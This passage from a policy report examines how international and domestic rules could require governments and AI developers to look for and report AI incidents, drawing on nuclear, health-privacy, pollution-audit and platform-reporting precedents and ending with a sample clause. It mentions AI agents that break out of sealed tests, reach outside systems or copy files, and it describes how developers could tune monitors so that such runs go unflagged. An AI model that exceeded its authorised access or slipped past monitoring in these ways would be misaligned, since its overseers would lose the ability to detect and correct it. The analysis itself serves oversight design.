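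Under the convention, a state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident at its facilities if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It can notify the affected countries directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and must give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention has no equivalent of Annex 1 of the International Health Regulations, and does not specify how many radiation detectors a state must install or how often it must inspect a reactor.

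The later 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety fills part of the gap. It requires states with civil nuclear power stations to have a regulator, and requires operators to report significant incidents to it. Detectors in other countries fill more of the gap, because radioactive material drifts across borders. A government that chose not to look at its own reactor could therefore expect a neighbour to notice a large release.

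An outbreak is harder to trace from abroad than a nuclear accident, and an AI incident can be harder still. The victim of a break-in may not know that an AI model was responsible, and an incident inside a developer's own network may leave no trace abroad. Under a duty modelled on the nuclear convention, disclosure of AI incidents would therefore depend largely on whether the state where they happened investigated them and reported them honestly.

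### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI shortly before their presidents met in Washington in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces the two statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

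Neither government says which incidents justify using the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, notes that the governments also left open what information they would share and when the channel would start.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If an American AI agent copied files from a Chinese university without damaging anything, the United States would have to call Beijing under Triolo's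 threshold but probably not under Chan's.

Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, an American official could answer the hotline in good faith and know nothing about the incident. The state laws described above send reports to state officials, and the federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary.

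On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump then announced they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

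Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

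These meetings kept the dialogue going, but neither government has publicly described an incident it reported through the channel. A hotline can still be useful without a duty to investigate. If an AI system caused a blackout, a quick call might stop the other side from treating it as an attack. But a hotline helps only after someone has noticed the event and connected it to AI.

### Other agreements and proposals

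The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest among existing texts to a duty to look. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess and monitor the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. That exemption could cover much of what happens inside a frontier developer before it releases a model.

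The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for AI incident reports in 2025. The format has 29 criteria, including the harm and the system involved, and would let officials in different countries compare cases. Countries can choose whether to adopt it, and it does not help with incidents that nobody has found.

A group of Chinese and Western scientists went further in a statement from a 2024 meeting in Venice organised by the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed agreements under which national AI safety authorities would commit to incident reporting, model registration and "tripwires", warning signs that would require a response. They also called for research into verification. The agreements remain a proposal, but they would be closer to the health rules than to the nuclear convention, because registration and tripwires would give a government a reason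 to examine its developers before an accident.

| Arrangement | Must a state report incidents to others? | Must it look for them? |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Yes, within 24 hours of assessing them | Yes, it must maintain the capacity to detect them |
| Nuclear notification convention | Yes, if a release may affect another country | No general duty |
| US–China channel | No published rule | No published rule |
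| Council of Europe AI convention | No | It must assess and monitor risks, with exemptions for national security and much research |
| OECD reporting format | No, it is voluntary | No |
| Venice proposal | Yes, if states adopted it | In part, through registration and tripwires |

No current international arrangement clearly requires a government to look for incidents inside its own AI laboratories. Within the EU, the AI Act comes closest, but it places the duty to test on developers.

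### What verification would need

Existing research on verification mostly concerns AI development rather than incidents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised data centres or training runs, including satellite images, energy monitoring, inspections and devices built into chips. These methods may reveal that a large model is in training, but they would not reveal that an agent escaped from a test or that nobody read its transcript.

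To check for that, an inspector would need complete records. Suppose a data centre's hardware logs show 50,000 agent runs in a month, but the developer can produce transcripts of only 44,000. The inspector could ask why 12% of the transcripts were missing, even without knowing what happened in those 6,000 runs. This check would work only if the developer could not alter the hardware logs.

The inspector would then have to search the transcripts. A random sample could easily miss incidents as rare as the break-ins at Anthropic, so the two governments could instead agree on a set of searches and require each developer to run them on every transcript. One such search could be for signs that an agent had reached the internet from a sealed test.

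Secrecy is a serious obstacle. Transcripts can reveal what a model can do and how to attack it, so neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors read them. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. Each country's own regulator could run the agreed searches and pass on only the results, but the other side would then have to trust that regulator. A neutral body could check that the searches covered all the records without publishing their contents, much as the IAEA's inspectors check civil nuclear material, but states have not offered the access it would need. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

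On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would also announce a process for internal controls meant to stop models from entering systems unexpectedly. These measures could produce the information that an international channel needs, but the agreement is voluntary, and the milestones CNA lists do not include reporting incidents to the US or other governments.

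States could copy the health rules on verification requests sooner than agree on inspections. If a Chinese hospital traced an intrusion to an American developer's network, China could send the evidence through the channel, and the United States would have 24 hours to acknowledge it and share what it knew. To be more useful than the health rules, the agreement would have to require the United States to search the developer's logs as well as share information it already had. The United States would need a law giving officials access to those logs.

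## Rules that make looking the safer choice

Access to a developer's logs is useful only if the developer kept them and someone investigates the unusual entries. Regulators of other industries have tried to ensure both by setting deadlines for evaluating anomalies, treating companies as knowing what they should have found, and sending in inspectors the companies did not choose. Each method changes a different part of the decision rule, and each has weaknesses.

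### A deadline for evaluating anomalies

An American carmaker can postpone a report by never deciding whether a fault is a safety defect. Nuclear suppliers have a limited time to decide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) covers reactor operators and the companies that sell them safety-related parts. A part has a "deviation" if it departs from the technical requirements in its purchase contract. If the deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, it is a "defect", and the company must report it.

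A company has 60 days from discovering a deviation to evaluate it. If it can't finish in time, it must send the NRC an interim report within the same 60 days, describing the problem and saying when the evaluation will be complete. For example, a supplier that records on 2 March 2026 that a batch of relays contains the wrong spring has until 1 May to finish its evaluation or send an interim report.

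| Latest date | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|
| 1 May | Finish the evaluation or send an interim report |
| 8 May | If it found a defect, tell a director or responsible officer |
| 10 May | Notify the NRC |
| 7 June | Send a full written report |

As with the 48-hour assessment duty in the International Health Regulations, a slow committee no longer holds up the whole process. The rule also requires a supplier that can't carry out the evaluation to tell its customers within five working days, so that they can do it. Operators do use interim reports. NRC's *Part 21 Reports* lists one from the FitzPatrick nuclear plant in January 2026 about a type of relay.

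A duty to evaluate changes when the penalty *F* applies. In the original decision rule, an operator pays *F* only if there is a problem and an outsider finds it. But an inspector can notice a missing evaluation even if the part turns out to be sound. If *i* is the chance of that, the expected cost of not looking becomes

*p*(*D* + *qR*) + *iF*

With the cheese factory's starting figures, looking costs $110,000 and not looking costs $35,000 plus *iF*, where *F* is the penalty for not looking and *i* is the chance of incurring it. If *i* is 25%, a penalty of $300,000 makes the two costs equal. The penalty had to be $15 million when it depended on somebody finding the problem itself.

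### How the nuclear deadline failed

The 60 days start at "discovery", which the rule defines as the completion of the document that first identifies the deviation. An engineer who notices the wrong spring and writes nothing down does not start the 60-day period. The company must have procedures for evaluating deviations, but an inspector cannot easily find a deviation that nobody recorded.

In 1991 the NRC created a larger weakness while trying to cut paperwork. It amended Part 21 so that operators could satisfy it by evaluating and reporting defects under a separate rule, which requires them to report certain events at their plants. But the event rule generally requires a report only if a plant has actually lost a safety function, whereas Part 21 covers defects that could cause such a loss. If one of four cooling pumps breaks because of a flaw in its casting, the other three keep working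 and the operator may have no event to report. Operators of other plants with the same pumps would still want to know about the flaw.

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011), companies running at least 28% of American reactors did not normally report defects unless the event rule also required it. Over a ten-month period, NRC staff found 24 event reports that pointed to a reportable defect but had not led to a Part 21 report. The NRC had at least heard of these events. The auditors also read the control-room logs of three reactors and concluded that for every failure of a safety-related part that operators reported, several others fell below the event threshold.

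This was probably not strategic ignorance in most cases. The NRC's guidance supported the operators' reading, and some of its inspectors shared it. But the operators had little to fear from being wrong. The NRC's routine inspections did not cover Part 21 reporting, and the agency had imposed no civil penalty on a plant operator for such a lapse in at least eight years, so both *i* and *F* were close to zero.

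Fixes have been slow. In *Status of Recommendations*, Ordaz (2017) told the auditors that NRC staff were still acting on their advice six years later. In *Evaluating Deviations and Reporting Defects and Noncompliance Under 10 CFR Part 21* (2018), NRC endorsed clearer industry guidance and conceded that earlier advice had not reduced the number of violations inspectors found. The 1991 shortcut was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. Part 21 may yet change, because HPS (2026), a society of radiation-safety professionals, lists it among the rules affected by a proposal on very small reactors.

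### Presuming a breach until the company shows otherwise

American health-privacy law deals with unread evidence more directly. Rules based on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require hospitals and insurers to tell patients when somebody has gained improper access to their records. According to eCFR, a hospital is treated as discovering a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The text printed by the government's publisher (GPO, 2020) also treats the hospital as knowing what its staff knew or should have known, except for the person who committed the breach.

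Suppose an employee's account opens 10,000 patient files on the night of 3 March. A careful hospital would check its logs weekly and notice on 10 March, but this one doesn't look until 20 June. The law allows at most 60 days from discovery to notify patients, and it treats the breach as discovered on 10 March, when a careful hospital would have noticed it. The deadline therefore passed on 9 May, before anyone at the hospital knew of the breach.

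A second provision applies once a hospital knows that someone had improper access to patient information. Until 2013, the hospital had to notify patients only if the access posed a significant risk of harm. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that some organisations had set this threshold higher than HHS intended, according to National Law Review. Since 2013, the law has presumed a breach unless the organisation uses a risk assessment to show that "there is a low probability" that someone compromised the information (rule quoted by HealthBlawg, 2013). The burden of proof is now on the organisation, according to Inside Privacy.

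A hypothetical hospital would pay $200,000 to notify patients and would pay $15,000 for an investigation. The investigation has a 40% chance of showing that notice is unnecessary.

| | Harm test before 2013 | Presumption since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital does not investigate | $0, unless somebody else shows a serious risk | $200,000 |
| Hospital investigates | $135,000 | $135,000 |

Under the presumption, a law-abiding hospital incurs *R* if it stays ignorant, as though *q* had risen to 100%, and can avoid *R* only by looking. The rule has the same effect as the suspicious buyers in Matthews and Postlewaite's model, who treat silence as bad news. HHS applied the rule to ransomware in 2016, so a hospital whose files criminals have encrypted cannot stay silent merely because it has found no proof that they copied anything.

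The presumption applies only once the hospital knows of the improper access, or should have known of it through "reasonable diligence", a term whose meaning is open to dispute. The hospital also writes its own risk assessment. HHS's experience before 2013 is fair evidence that some organisations used a vague test to avoid notifying patients, but it does not show that they investigate more carefully now. Comparing the number of breaches reported before and after the change would not settle this, because hacking increased over the same period.

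### Auditors the company does not choose

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state already required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

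Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new auditing system for two years. The regulator's side picked each factory's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the true share was 59% according to the repeat measurements. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it was not. These more honest readings also led factories to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

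In the decision rule, such an auditor raises *q* because the factory no longer controls the person who might find the problem. The trial tested the changes as a package, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment from that of repeat measurements or accuracy bonuses. It also dealt with auditors who falsified or softened measurements they had taken. An auditor of AI transcripts would have to recognise an incident as well as report it honestly, and recognising one is harder than reading a pollution meter.

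Under the audits Illinois will require from 2028, by contrast, the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to rehire them. An auditor who wants next year's contract has much the same worry about being rehired as the auditors in the trial's control group.

### Making zero mean something

A company that reports no incidents may have searched thoroughly or not at all. Regulators can tell the difference only if companies are required to keep records and say how much they searched. For example, the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looked into counterfeit parts at nuclear plants and found that the extent of the problem was unknown, because operators usually had to track such parts only when a case was serious enough to report.

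Suppose a developer reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts and finds no incidents. If the true share of runs with an incident is *x*, the chance of this result is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *x* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest rate reasonably consistent with finding none.

| Transcripts read | Incidents found | Incidents there could still be in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | About 3,000 |
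| 1,000 | 0 | About 300 |
| 50,000 | 0 | About 6 |

Without the first column, all three developers would look equally safe. Southern Water's missing samples counted as passes for a similar reason. A bank required to publish the share of alerts it reviewed could not have hidden caps like U.S. Bank's. Such a rule mainly raises *i*, the chance that somebody notices that an organization isn't looking.

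Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. Their case study of chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it found 2 matching entries in a public incident database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Their estimate of the harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 figure probably comes from three entries that each describe many people, one of them based on numbers OpenAI published about its own users. A company that counts harmful conversations on its own product and publishes the number can therefore make the record look much worse.

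Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately and decline to classify a trend when the data are too poor. This is a good rule for regulators too, because it stops them from treating missing data as good news. But requiring companies to report how much they review encourages them to review whatever is easiest. A developer could read 50,000 routine transcripts and never look at the cybersecurity tests, so the regulator has to specify how the company picks its sample.

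### A discount for finding it yourself

Regulators can also lower *R* for operators that find and report their own problems. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that discovers a violation through a systematic review and discloses it within 21 days can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It must still repair the damage and may have to give up any money it saved by breaking the law. The company must disclose the violation before the agency or anyone else would have found it. The reduced fine does not apply to violations found through monitoring that the law already requires.

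Such discounts help less when most of *R* comes from lawsuits or lost customers, because a regulator cannot waive those costs. Anonymous reporting reduces them too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's for aviation, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe cases. With anonymous reports, as with anonymous milk tests, officials may be unable to warn the people affected.

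### Online platforms: report what you know, but no need to search

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, once they have actual knowledge of it. The section expressly does not require platforms to monitor their users or search for the material. Many platforms scan anyway, usually by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints of known images.

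The Center's figures for 2023 show how much the results vary.

| Service or company | Reports in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 17.8 million |
| Instagram | 11.4 million |
| Google | 1.5 million |
| WhatsApp | 1.4 million |
| Apple | 267 |

Apple did not scan its customers' stored photographs for known abuse images, while Facebook and Google searched widely. A low number of reports from Apple would therefore not show that its customers rarely store such images. The services also differ in what people use them for, and some encrypt messages so that the company cannot read them. Still, a company that searches less finds fewer images to report, and it breaks no law by doing so.

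Congress had a serious reason not to require companies to search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not searches that companies make on their own initiative. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a duty to report did not by itself make an internet company an agent of the government. If the law also required companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf without a warrant, and courts might exclude the images as evidence, which could make it harder to convict people.

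Scanning also intrudes on innocent people. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account and alerted the authorities. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on customers' devices, but abandoned it after privacy experts objected that governments could demand searches for other material.

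Since Congress raised the fines in 2024, a large platform can owe up to $1 million for a repeated, knowing failure to report. A platform that never scans is much less exposed to these fines. Like the penalty for concealment, *G*, a heavier fine can make a reluctant company less willing to look.

This argument for leaving a gap does not easily apply to AI developers. A transcript of an agent hacking into a simulated network is a record of the developer's own experiment, and reading it invades nobody's privacy. But a law that required developers to search customers' conversations with a chatbot for signs of trouble would raise most of the same objections as compulsory scanning of messages, so a duty to look should start with training, testing and internal use.

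### Too many reports

A duty to look can also overwhelm an authority with reports. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) modelled this problem for banks in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, a bank knows more than the government about which transactions look odd, and it shares what it knows by filing reports. If a transaction it did not report later proves to be money laundering, the bank pays a fine, even if it had good reason to think the transaction harmless.

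Suppose filing a report costs $100 and the fine for failing to report is $100,000. A bank that wants to save money reports any transaction with more than a 0.1% chance of leading to a fine. If the fine rises to $1 million, the bank reports anything above 0.01%. Nearly all the additional reports are about innocent customers, and investigators have to find the important ones among them. A bank that reports every transaction tells the government nothing about which ones are suspicious. It also has no need to examine its customers, so over-reporting can become a way of not looking.

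Takáts noted that American fines and reports had risen sharply while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, which fits the model but could have other causes. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks more selective, which suits an industry that reports too much. But it would also discourage a company from reporting something it had honestly found, so it would be a poor choice for an industry that reports too little.

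Reports about child abuse images have a similar problem. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed police officers, platform staff and others for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that police received far more reports than they could investigate and often could not tell which to take up first, partly because platforms left out important details.

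A duty to evaluate, as in the nuclear rule, can reduce over-reporting because the company has to sort its anomalies before reporting the serious ones. The HIPAA presumption encourages over-reporting, since notifying patients may be cheaper than proving that they have nothing to worry about. A presumption is therefore safer when it applies to a narrow class of events.

### Investigations that leave little in writing

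Lawyers can weaken a duty to investigate without violating it. Under legal privilege, American courts generally let a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and documents prepared for a lawsuit. After a data breach, companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping the findings will also be privileged.

Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations for improving security. Lawyers also limited what investigators could say to the breached company's technical staff. One reason was a 2020 ruling that ordered the bank Capital One to give the customers suing it a copy of its investigators' report on a breach.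 The court took into account that the bank had shared the report widely, including with regulators.

In these cases the company investigates but shares its findings only with those it must, so the engineers who could prevent the next breach may never learn exactly how the last one happened. Lawyers have a legitimate reason to advise this, because a frank report can badly damage a client's case in court. Under a rule like Part 21, where the deadline starts when a document is completed, the same advice also delays the duty to report.

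Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods argue that confidentiality for this work should not depend on having a lawyer in charge. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. An insured company that avoided writing one might then have to bear its own losses. Legislators could go further and require a factual account while barring its use in private lawsuits. Victims would then have to prove their case from other evidence, which would put them at a real disadvantage.

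### A sample clause for AI developers

The following invented clause sets minimum requirements of the kind Arnold and Llerena call for. It applies to a developer's training, testing and internal use of AI agents, but not to customers' conversations.

1. The developer shall keep a complete record of every agent run for two years.
2. An anomaly is any alert, complaint or record suggesting that an agent exceeded its authorised limits. The developer has notice of an anomaly when it receives the information, whether or not anyone has read it or written it up.
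3. The developer shall evaluate each anomaly within 14 days of notice, or send the authority an interim report saying what remains unknown and when it will finish.
4. If an agent reached a system outside the developer's control without permission, the authority shall treat the event as a reportable incident unless the developer demonstrates a low probability of harm.
5. Every quarter the developer shall report how many runs took place, how many it searched and by what methods, its alert thresholds and the number of anomalies, even if it found no incidents.
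6. The authority shall choose an auditor and pay it from a common fund. The auditor shall run the authority's list of searches on all records and read a random sample of the rest.
7. For each incident the developer shall write a factual account, stating when the first sign arrived, who saw it and whether similar events came before. Private litigants may not use the account in court.
8. The developer owes a penalty for a missing record or evaluation even if no incident occurred. It owes none for an incident that it finds itself and reports on time.

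The second paragraph does not depend on completed documents, as the nuclear rule does, and would count an unread transcript as received information. The third adopts the interim report. The fourth uses the HIPAA presumption, but only for events that affect outsiders, to limit the number of reports. Most anomalies would appear only as a figure in the quarterly report.

The clause would be expensive because complete records of millions of runs take up a great deal of storage. People who wanted to learn how a model attacks computers might also try to steal those records. Fourteen days may be too short when a single fault produces thousands of anomalies. The authority would need the power to adjust the details and to let a developer evaluate similar anomalies together.

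### Raising the alarm threshold

Suppose a developer carries out 50,000 agent runs a month. Its monitoring software scores each run for suspicious behaviour, and staff read the 400 runs that score above 70. Managers who dislike the results raise the threshold to 95, and the software flags only 10 runs a month. Staff evaluate all 10 on time, and the developer reports no incidents.

In its next quarterly report, the developer has to disclose the new threshold and the fall in the number of runs searched. It may say the old threshold produced too many false alarms, which could be true. The auditor can check by reading 100 of the 390 runs a month that now fall between the old and new thresholds. If the sample contains only two oddities, both harmless, the managers were probably right. If it contains 15 runs in which agents exceeded their limits, the developer had notice of each when its computers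 stored the record. It then owes a penalty for every evaluation it missed, and nobody has to prove what the managers intended.

A more careful developer could design software that gives low scores to behaviour the developer would rather not see, such as connections to outside websites. Few suspicious runs would then fall just below the threshold, and a random sample of the remaining 50,000 could easily miss a handful of break-ins. The authority's searches would find the break-ins if its list included unexpected internet connections. If agents misbehaved in a way that was not on the list, the developer could stay ignorant, at least until someone thought of a new search to run on the stored records.
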